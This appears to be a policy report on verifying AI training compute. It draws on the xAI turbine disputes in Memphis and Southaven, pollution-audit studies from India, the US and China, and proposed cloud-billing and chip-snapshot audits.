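A statement by the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, was easier to test. A few days after SELC published its photographs, Young said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. An idle turbine looks much like a working one in an ordinary photograph, but a thermal camera can tell them apart because a working turbine gives off hot exhaust. SELC chartered a second flight, and the thermal images showed more than 30 turbines running. SELC obtained the images some days after Young spoke, so xAI could have started more turbines in between, but it would have had to double the number. The checking delay for this claim was about two weeks at most, far shorter than for the permit application, because SELC already knew where to look and what to count.

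After SELC threatened to sue in June 2025, xAI removed the turbines that had no permit. The health department then approved the other 15 and said that xAI had met all applicable federal, state and local rules, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. The Greater Memphis Chamber called the 15 turbines a "secondary emergency backup power source", although the permit xAI had applied for would let them run all day, every day. An overseer estimating the site's electricity use from the permit would get a very different figure from one relying on the Chamber's description.

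SELC's clients appealed, arguing that the temporary turbines had been illegal. The air pollution board voted 6–1 to dismiss the appeal as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. Eighteen months after xAI installed the first turbines, no court or board had ruled on whether the company had needed permits for them. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its standards for gas turbines. The NAACP (2026), a civil rights organisation and one of SELC's clients, said the revision confirmed that even turbines running for less than a year require permits.

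### Southaven: no number to check

By then xAI had built a larger power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to supply its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines there would be exempt. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

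xAI began installing them on 1 August 2025. SELC dates the first public sign of them to November, when neighbours complained about the noise. The number then rose quickly:

| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 |
| February 2026 | 27 |
| May 2026 | 46 |
| June 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 69 |
| 31 August 2026 | 58 |

The February figure comes from a legal notice to xAI, and the June figure comes from court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*, found the peak of 69 in court documents and state records. A careful count in February would not have included 42 of the turbines that were there in July.

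In Memphis, there was an application to compare with the photographs. In Southaven, xAI added turbines without telling the state beforehand, and the regulator said the company did not have to, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. When the newspaper asked whether there was any limit on the number, the regulator replied that it was "evaluating the situation". If a company does not have to report how many turbines it has, an overseer may have no declared number to check.

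Journalists did some of the checking instead. For *'A different set of rules'*, Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera less than two weeks after the EPA's statement, and it later reported that more than a dozen of the 27 turbines were running. Together the 27 turbines could generate 495 megawatts, but if only 13 were running, output might have been about half that or less.

The state approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026. In July, it and the company agreed on a timetable for removing all 69 temporary ones by July 2027. Some of these can stay past their original deadline because supply problems have delayed the permanent plant. According to a company statement in the Clarke County Tribune, that plant will have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts.

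The NAACP sued xAI over its Mississippi gas turbines in April 2026. The US Justice Department sided with xAI and tried to end the case, but the court refused on 19 October, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (Earthjustice, 2026), a statement from the NAACP's lawyers. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt from air permits as mobile sources, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). xAI had argued that it relied on the state regulator's view. Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of that view, but said the court was not bound by it.

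The ruling lets the case continue but does not impose a penalty. It concerns permits, so it is not a finding that xAI lied. It came 15 months after the first turbines arrived, when their original 12 months had run out.

Those 15 months are much longer than a training run. At roughly 1 kilowatt each, as before, 495 megawatts can power 495,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 hours and California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days.

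### Estimating a data centre's capacity from outside

The Memphis photographs were a one-off, but Epoch AI uses a similar approach to estimate the capacity of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is especially useful evidence because almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A large AI data centre produces so much heat that the equipment for removing it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. An analyst can count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the power the site could use.

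The result is rough, because two cooling units that look alike from above can remove different amounts of heat, depending on the model and fan speed. Operators also install spare units and may set up cooling for a whole building before filling it with chips.

A turbine count is a poor guide to capacity unless the observer also knows the model. The 27 temporary turbines in Southaven averaged about 18 megawatts, while the 41 permanent ones will average about 29. In August 2024, when the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) could not get documents on the Memphis turbines, the best public figure for the smaller ones was 2.5 megawatts each. SELC (2024) told the health department that this figure apparently came from an X user with no connection to xAI who had looked at satellite images.

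If an analyst estimates a site's capacity at 300 megawatts and could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure lies between 150 and 600 megawatts, enough for 150,000 to 600,000 H100s. At 20% to 60% utilisation, a single 90-day training run using the whole site would total between 2.3 × 10²⁶ and 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This twelvefold range is too wide to check a developer's reported total to within 30%. But even the lowest figure is 23 times the EU threshold, which is enough to question a developer that reported no large run.

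Company statements can provide a rough check on such estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. That many H100s would need about 1.5 gigawatts. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so Colossus 2 should need less, which is roughly consistent with the 1.2 gigawatts planned for Southaven. The agreement may be partly coincidental, since the site can also draw power from the grid and the Southaven plant serves both of xAI's Memphis data centres.

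Satellites can also measure pollution. SELC cites a *Time* article about a study that used NASA data and found 3% more nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that gas turbines emit, after xAI arrived in Memphis. Archived measurements like these let researchers check months when nobody was watching the site. But traffic, other industry or the weather could plausibly cause a 3% change, so on its own the study is weak evidence of how hard the turbines were running.

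### Why heat does not identify the computation

Like meter readings, a series of thermal images can show that a site has been busy for months, but not whether it did a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP or a thousand small jobs.

Outside observation is mostly useful for finding undeclared sites, because a large building with its own power plant is hard to hide. Even for that task, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* classes satellite images as a supplement, less robust than security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, or information from staff. An overseer that has found a site still needs records from inside to match the chips' use to their capacity.

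Air permits are much easier to enforce from a photograph than compute thresholds are. US law decides whether a plant is a major source of pollution largely by how much it could emit, which is why the NAACP's lawyers describe Southaven by its potential to release more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Anyone who knows the number of turbines and their ratings can largely work out that potential. A compute threshold depends on how many operations a developer actually performed, and a photograph of the machinery shows only an upper limit. Regulators could follow the permit approach by basing duties on cluster size, as the abandoned US reporting rule would have done. Outsiders could then check more of what the law requires, but the duties would also fall on large sites that never train a frontier model.

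The observation was also haphazard. Residents were the first to notice the turbines in Memphis, and residents' noise complaints drew attention to the ones in Southaven. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* puts the Southaven plant half a mile from the nearest homes. A similar plant in a desert might run much longer before anyone checked it from the air.

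### Electricity that no utility meters

On-site generation weakens the utility's records as an outside check, because the utility's meter measures only the power that arrives from the grid.

If a data centre uses 300 megawatts and generates 250 of them itself, the utility records only 50. If the developer then reported a sixth of its true training compute, the utility's figure, though correct, would appear to confirm the false report.

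The generator can also be on a different site from the data centre. The Southaven plant is in Mississippi and the data centres it supplies are in Tennessee, so they have different environmental regulators. Someone who examined only the grid supply to Colossus 2 could miss most of its electricity.

A compulsory energy survey could ask operators how much power they generate, but the answer would be self-reported. The gas supplier's records would be a better check, because the supplier has its own meter and a commercial reason to read it accurately. Small gas turbines typically turn about 30% to 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. If the records showed 34 gigawatt-hours of fuel delivered in a day, the plant would have generated between about 10 and 14 gigawatt-hours, a much narrower range than any count of fans or turbines could give. An overseer would have to add this to the utility's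 figure to get the site's total, and would need the legal power to obtain both.

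## Evidence from pollution control on auditors, inspection schedules and automatic meters

Environmental regulators also depend on figures that the businesses they regulate produce or pay for. Economists have tested several ways to make those figures more accurate, but nobody has yet done such tests for reports on AI training.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired by factories reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while independent teams found that 59% did. When researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked their work, false reports of compliance fell by about four-fifths. Inspecting factories twice as often had much less effect. In the United States, air was dirtier on days when the official monitors were not scheduled to run. In China, reported pollution rose by 35% after the country switched to automatic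 monitors.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the factory

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and files a report by 15 February of the following year. An auditor that files a false report can lose its certificate, and a factory that files no report can lose its water and electricity. But the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

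*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant, the most common type of factory, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably writing down readings they had never taken.

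The researchers and the board ran a two-year trial with all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 240 kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the auditor's visit.
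- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Those plants' auditors had reported 73% of particulate readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% fell in that range, and most of the rest were above the limit.

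The next table covers all the pollutants, using percentages worked out from the published estimates:

| | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Advance notice can explain little of the 29-point gap between audits and back-checks under the old system. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters properly that day, and an honest auditor could have recorded less pollution than an unannounced back-check. But auditors in the reformed group also arranged their visits in advance, and their gap was only 5 points.

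In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution where the factory wasn't paying them, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. Two findings offer hints about individual changes. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors who had recently had a back-check at a plant under the old system became more accurate at other plants under that system. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

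### Better reports and lower emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the reduction was in water pollution.

A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. The researchers think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

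The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because an honest report put them at the greatest risk of punishment. When the board's own inspectors found a plant over a limit but below 1.5 times that limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when the reading was above ten times the limit.

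More accurate compute reports would probably also change developers' behaviour only where a regulator was likely to act on them. An accurate audit gives a company no reason to train less if it expects no consequences for training above a threshold.

The researchers tentatively estimated the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but they left out some of the cost of reducing pollution. J-PAL, a research centre that supports such trials, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the board began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015. It is less certain that the improvement will last, because Duflo and colleagues measured two years and warned that the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

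### Back-checks with only a few developers

A regulator could copy the Gujarat reform fairly directly for compute reports. It could collect a fee from every developer, assign the auditors itself, and have a second team repeat some of the calculations from the original logs. But several features of the trial would be hard to reproduce.

Random back-checks deter an auditor more when it has many clients. In Gujarat, an audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports and each had a 20% chance of being back-checked, the chance of at least one back-check would be 96%. At the same rate, an AI auditor that falsified reports for two developers would face only a 36% chance. But a regulator could back-check every AI report at little cost, because there would be few companies to cover. The US Bureau of Industry and Security expected its proposed reporting rule to apply to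 at most 15.

Suspicious patterns are also harder to see when there are few reports. In Gujarat, hundreds of readings fell just under the limit, so the cluster was obvious, and back-checks then showed that it did not reflect actual emissions. Among a few dozen compute reports, four or five totals just below 10²⁵ FLOP could be chance. They could also be accurate, because a developer can plan a run that stops at 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas a factory operator cannot easily aim for 95% of a limit when emissions fluctuate.

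A back-check at a factory works because the factory is still operating ten days later and the colleges can sample the same chimney. Once a training run is over, the second auditor has only the records the first one used, including any the developer falsified. A back-check during the run would be stronger, since the second auditor could read the chips' counters and the power meters directly.

The reform also left some false reports in place. A 5-point gap is a large improvement if the aim is to reduce a region's average pollution, because the remaining errors are spread over many plants. It is less useful to an overseer trying to prevent one particular training run, because a single false report could concern the largest run of the year, and accurate reports on other runs would do little to make up for it.

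Expertise and secrecy are further obstacles. The engineering colleges in Gujarat had experience with the measurements they were checking. People who can interpret the logs of a cluster of 100,000 chips are scarcer, and many of them work for AI developers or recently did. Training logs also reveal more about a developer's methods than a water sample reveals about a factory's business, so a developer could reasonably object if the regulator assigned it an auditor that had just come from a competitor.

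Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need a long time to learn how a client works. This would suit AI developers, because their systems are complicated and fewer auditors would learn their secrets. But it would also give the developer and auditor more time to become friendly.

### Twice as many inspections, slightly less pollution

The same four economists also tested whether Gujarat's own inspectors should visit more often. According to J-PAL's summary of the trial, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 highly polluting plants in three districts for extra inspections and left the other 479 as a comparison. Each plant in the first group was certain of a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The board could not choose which of these plants received the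 extra visits.

Plants in the first group received about four visits a year instead of two, according to preliminary figures from 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development policy. The inspectors, many of them recently retired from the board, cited these plants for more violations and more often threatened them with closure.

Yet Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance improved only slightly. Most of the plants that responded had been just above a limit and moved to just below it.

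This result is puzzling because the plants already had equipment that would have sharply reduced their pollution, and the board could shut them down for not using it. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, explains the result by the kinds of violations the extra visits found. In the group with extra visits, inspectors found many more plants at one or two times the limit. They found no more plants at five or ten times the limit, because the board already knew about most of those and was visiting them often. The board punished only the extreme cases, so an average plant had little to fear even from daily visits.

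When the board chose which plants to visit, it visited some far more often than others. Half of the plants received fewer than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. The researchers modeled how the board chose plants and how the plants responded, and used the trial to estimate the model's main quantities. In the model, a visit the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

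That threefold advantage comes from a simulation, because the researchers did not run a trial in which the board chose where the extra visits went. Some support comes from the United States, where the EPA monitors and fines repeat offenders more heavily. *Escalation of Scrutiny*, by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, estimates that ending this practice would raise pollution damage by 164%. That estimate also relies on a model, but one built on US data.

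These results suggest that auditing AI developers more often may not achieve much by itself. If a regulator audits every developer four times a year instead of twice, most of the extra visits will go to companies that were reporting accurately or were far from a threshold. The regulator would do better to start with sites that have a much larger power supply than their declared training would need.

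The case for targeting inspections based on past violations is weaker for AI in one respect. A factory that polluted heavily last year will probably do so again, but a developer could follow the rules for years and then carry out one forbidden run. Inspectors who relied on its record would probably be elsewhere when that happened. Some random visits are therefore worth keeping even if most find nothing. The regulator can also use them to estimate how common violations are among companies it does not suspect.

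Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information about how much each plant polluted, so it targeted inspections imperfectly. Its spot checks lasted about half an hour, so four visits covered about two hours of a plant's year. An auditor who can read a cluster's stored logs can review much more than two hours of operation in one visit, as long as the logs are complete.

More visits also require more inspectors. Gujarat recruited retired staff from its pollution board, but a new regulator such as the EU's AI Office has few retired staff to recruit.

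### Cleaner air on monitoring days

Many official air monitors in the United States do not run every day. Under the federal Clean Air Act, some collect a sample only once every six days, on dates anyone can know in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) tested whether polluters took advantage of this schedule, using satellite measurements of the air around the monitors, which continue on days when the monitors are off.

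The air was significantly worse on the unmonitored days. Weekly patterns, such as lighter traffic on Sundays, probably don't explain this, because monitoring every sixth day covers each day of the week equally often. Zou attributes the difference to short-term reductions in pollution on monitored days. The difference was largest in periods of high pollution, when a city was most at risk of breaking the federal standard.

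Some local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions, since cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, the differences were largest in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest. The worst-affected counties tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing or mining.

A one-day reduction can badly distort the official record, because the record contains only monitored days. Suppose pollution is 100 units on five days and 90 on the sixth, when it is monitored. The true average is 98.3, but the record shows 90. The city appears to have cut its pollution by 10%, when the real cut is less than 2%.

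In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether local governments switch off their air quality monitors when they expect high pollution. They compared when monitors were off with the dates of local air quality alerts, which governments issue based on their own forecasts. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on alert days. Across more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. Most places showed no such pattern, but an overseer still cannot assume that readings are missing by accident.

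The EPA's Inspector General has since examined how the agency oversees these schedules. According to *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*, a summary by the law firm Mitchell Williams, the Inspector General's report describes monitoring sites that operate every three, six or twelve days and calls the difference between their "online" and "offline" days a pollution gap.

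A developer could exploit a known schedule much more thoroughly than a city can, because a city cannot stop all its traffic and factories for a day. The developer can save the training run's progress, use the cluster to answer users' questions on the day of the inspection and resume training the next morning. If inspectors looked at a cluster one day in six on known dates, a 90-day run would take about 108 days, and no inspector would see it. A developer determined to hide a run might accept that 18-day delay.

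One good defence is to keep the dates secret, as the Gujarat inspection trial did by fixing the odds of a visit in each quarter but not the day. Under those odds, a training run that filled one of the later quarters would have had a one-in-three chance of escaping inspection, whatever day it started. Another is to use a meter that adds up everything since the last reading. An air monitor samples the air on a particular day, whereas an ordinary electricity meter counts every kilowatt-hour, so pausing a run on the day of the reading would not hide earlier use. Schedules matter most for checks that record a single moment, such as an inspection of what the chips are running.

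A cumulative meter doesn't help if the operator can disconnect it. A regulator could remove most of the incentive to disconnect it by assuming that a cluster kept training through any gap in its records. For the 10,000 H100s in the earlier examples, each missing day would add about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP to the declared total. Honest operators also have equipment failures, so the rule would need an exception for gaps that a second source, such as the utility, could explain.

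### Automatic monitors in China

China's central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental results since 2005, which gave them a reason to want low pollution readings. When the country automated its air monitors, cities switched over on different days. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used those dates to test the figures from before the switch.

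They compared reported pollution shortly before and shortly after each switch, in 654 comparisons. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, works because factories, traffic and weather rarely change abruptly on the day of a switch. A jump that appears across many different switch dates therefore probably reflects a change in reporting.

Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were correct, earlier readings had been about 26% too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that people would have protected themselves more if they had had better information.

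Greenstone and colleagues call the earlier information "biased and imperfect", so some of the 35% may not have been deliberate. The size of the error matters to an overseer whatever its cause. A developer that reported 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the same error would really have used 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold and slightly outside the 30% margin the Commission allows.

Automatic reporting from chips or power meters would make it harder for a company to alter a figure between measuring and filing it, and would nearly eliminate the reporting delay. But unlike an air monitor, which measures the pollutant that the law limits, a power meter measures only electricity. Automation would not improve the assumptions needed to convert that reading into training compute.

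The law may also have to change before a regulator can use automatic readings. Microeconomic Insights notes that India wrote its pollution limits around inspectors taking samples in person, so it is unclear whether the authorities can punish a plant based on a continuous monitor's reading. A similar problem could arise under the EU's guidelines, which accept a developer's best estimate of its compute. If a meter gave a different figure, the developer could argue that it had still followed the guidelines.

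### Tampering and side contracts

Automation did not end manipulation in China, because city officials still looked after the machines. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) cite official accounts of people spraying water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes removed it when the readings became implausibly low. In *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, Turiel and Kaufmann compared hourly government readings from five cities with those from monitors at US diplomatic missions between January 2015 and June 2017, and also concluded that there was misreporting.

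At the start of 2016, the central government took the monitors away from the cities and gave them to six private firms. The arrangement resembled the Gujarat reform. The central government chose and paid the firms, each firm covered cities in several distant provinces, and the cities had no say in which firm they got.

Cities found another way to pay the firms, through the monitoring equipment and services that local environmental bureaus buy for themselves, often from the same six firms. Fisman and colleagues studied the pairs of cities and firms that signed at least one such contract between 2015 and 2018. After the reform, the chance that a city gave a contract in any quarter to the firm running its official monitors rose by about 17 percentage points. The rate for all pairs in 2015 was 12.5%.

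Once a city had signed such a contract, the pollution reported by its official monitors fell by 3.3% to 5%, but satellite measurements of the same areas showed no significant change. The rise in contracts came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger, and so still eligible for promotion. Officials in cities with these contracts also became less likely to penalise factories within 15 kilometres of a monitor, compared with factories farther away.

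This evidence is less secure than a randomised trial because cities chose whether to sign a contract. Satellite estimates also track ground readings only loosely and could miss a real improvement of a few per cent. But the two measures moved together until the first contract and then diverged, as one would expect if the contracts led to lower readings rather than cleaner air.

A distortion of 3% to 5% is small compared with the 35% jump that followed automation, so the new system probably remained more accurate than the old one. But the distortion may have had a much larger effect on air quality. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that, in heavily polluted cities, the side contracts cancelled 65% to 130% of the improvement expected from better monitoring. If a small error in the readings is enough to satisfy the authorities, a city no longer needs to make its factories cleaner.

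An overseer of AI audits therefore has to control the audit fee and every other payment between a developer and its auditor. A developer could offer consulting work, cheap computing time or early access to its models, and none of these would appear in the audit accounts. The ban on such ties in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would block the method the Chinese cities used. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

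Collusion over compute reports would also be harder to detect. The Chinese researchers had a satellite reading for every monitor on every day, and with thousands of readings they could find a discrepancy of a few per cent. An estimate of training compute from satellite pictures can have a twelvefold range, as in the earlier example, so it would be unlikely to expose an auditor who took 5%, or even 50%, off a developer's total.

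## Audits proposed for frontier training runs

Researchers have proposed several ways for outsiders to audit a training run, from reading a cloud provider's bills to saving evidence inside the chips. Regulators could start with the bills within about a year, because providers already keep them. But bills show only how much computation a customer could have done. Methods that might prove what the chips actually computed still lack working prototypes. The audits possible today rely heavily on what the developer reports, and would miss a run it kept secret.

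In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical way to verify them.

### What a cloud provider's records show

*Governing Through the Cloud* sets out what data providers hold about their customers and how far a customer could distort it:

| Data | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
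|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Type of hardware rented and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and network traffic of the cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Utilisation of each chip | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and training data | No | Not applicable |

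The most reliable records, hardware and hours, set an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have done. If its chips could have performed at most 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the hours it paid for, it cannot have used that provider for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the limit is above 10²⁵ FLOP, an auditor cannot tell from the bill whether the customer did one large run, many small ones or no training at all.

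Data on power and network traffic can help sort computing jobs. In one set of tests, software using such data was 95% accurate across ten designs of AI model. However, the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, and real customers' work would probably be more varied and harder to sort. Even a 5% error rate would produce 500 mistakes among 10,000 jobs. If the provider first excluded every job too small to matter and had 40 left, it could expect two mistakes, and its staff could review all 40 by hand.

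### Twice-yearly reports on each customer

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose an audit based on these records. They have export controls in mind: the United States could sell AI chips to foreign cloud companies on condition that they limit how much computation they provide to certain customers. The audit has four steps:

1. The provider collects its bills, usage records and logs of which chips each customer used.
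2. It calculates each customer's compute.
3. It adds up the customer's jobs and compares them with the hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor.

The second step is the hardware method from the Llama example, which multiplies peak speed, utilisation, active seconds and number of chips. Take an invented customer, Company A, that rents 8,000 H100s for 120 days from 1 January and runs them at 40% utilisation:

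(9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × (1.04 × 10⁷) × 8,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The provider bills Company A for 23.0 million chip-hours. If the jobs in the company's logs add up to only 21 million, the company has to explain the other 2 million. Idle chips would be an innocent explanation. At the same utilisation, those hours could have produced 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold.

Where providers do not measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let them assume a standard value or estimate it from power use. If true utilisation is between 20% and 60%, Company A's total could be between 1.6 and 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The whole range is above the EU threshold, so the report would justify asking Company A what it had trained.

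A developer can also rent from several providers at once for ordinary commercial reasons. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information, much as banks do to detect fraud.

The reports would arrive too late to stop most runs. Company A's 120 days end on 30 April, and the report for the half-year could not be complete before 30 June. The auditor would then need time to check it, and the proposal sets no deadline for that.

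This delay is not technically necessary, since providers already record some customers' usage by the second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold. If a warning were set at half the EU threshold, Company A would trigger it on the 19th day, about 18 days before it could reach the threshold.

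Avellar and Grunewald think their audit could be running within about a year. They judged its cost only in general terms, but it should be cheaper than methods that need new hardware. They rate its effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated company could evade it. The legal basis is less ready than the records. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to cloud computing, although Congress was considering a bill that would let the Bureau do so. There are also no accredited auditors yet.

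Tying the reports to chip sales would partly solve the problem of jurisdiction, because the United States could then get figures from a provider abroad that wants American chips. It would have less leverage over a provider that already had enough chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* also warns that customers may move to countries without such rules, and recommends that governments coordinate their rules.

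Customers could object that usage records reveal their plans. Providers can calculate compute without seeing customers' code or data, and Avellar and Grunewald's proposal would cover only customers above a set number of chip-hours. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests a more private arrangement, in which providers contact the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The government would then not see most records, but providers would decide what counts as suspicious.

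### When the developer and the provider are one company

Provider records are much weaker evidence when the provider gains from the training. Google trains models in its own data centres, and in 2024 *Governing Through the Cloud* also pointed to OpenAI's financial ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon. In such cases the developer and the provider both profit from rapid progress, so they have unusually strong incentives to agree on a false report. The provider has the same conflict of interest as the auditors whom Gujarat's factories hired. The paper recommends more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules that make a provider's licence or its access to advanced chips depend on compliance.

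Audited financial accounts, which are prepared for other purposes, could provide additional evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists financial audits as a supplementary check on whether an organisation's cash flows add up. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, Company A would pay its provider $46 million. If the provider left Company A out of its compute report, the payment should still appear in both companies' books.

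When the developer owns the data centre, auditors have no rental payment to look for. The developer's accounts would include chip and electricity costs, but usually combined with its other costs. A developer that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres could omit a $46 million run from its compute report without creating a noticeable discrepancy with its accounts. Auditors using annual accounts are therefore more likely to detect an unreported data centre than an unreported training run.

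Determined evasion remains possible under any of these schemes, but Avellar and Grunewald argue that several imperfect checks together make it more expensive.

### Saving evidence inside the chips

Shavit's snapshot scheme, outlined earlier, would collect evidence from the chips themselves in five steps:

1. At random moments, each chip briefly pauses and saves a copy of the model weights in its memory. One chip holds only part of a large model.
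2. The chip calculates a hash of the copy, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. It stores the hash where the developer cannot change it.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, with intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from a registry, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
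5. The developer supplies the copy and transcript that match each hash. Inspectors then re-run short segments of the training to test whether one saved version of the model leads to the next.

Re-running only segments of a training run takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. It also limits the buildup of small random differences between runs on the same hardware, which would make a complete repeat diverge from the original.

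A large run uses many chips, and the inspectors need to find only one of them. Suppose 1% of a developer's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of holding none, so the chance that 299 chips all hold none is:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

The inspectors therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip with evidence. The number of samples depends heavily on the share of chips involved:

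| Share of chips that hold evidence | Samples for a 95% chance of finding some |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of inspections needed to catch a training run depends on the share of the developer's chips it uses, and hardly on the total number of chips once that total is large. A run on 5,000 chips uses 10% of a fleet of 50,000 but only 1% of a fleet of 500,000, so catching a run of the same size takes more inspections at a larger developer.

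A chip that took part in a run may have saved no copy during it. Shavit's example assumes that each chip saves one copy every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. If a run used 1% of the chips for a month, about 0.95% would hold evidence, and the inspectors would need to sample 314 chips instead of 299.

Shavit's full formula also includes the length of the run and how soon inspectors must detect it. For a developer with 100,000 H100s and a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP, 771 samples a year give a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end. If the limit is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 samples a year are enough, because a larger run has to use more chips or use them for longer.

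These odds apply to runs of at least twice the limit. A copy saved before the run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped there. To catch a run before it reaches the limit, inspectors would have to look for smaller runs and sample chips continuously.

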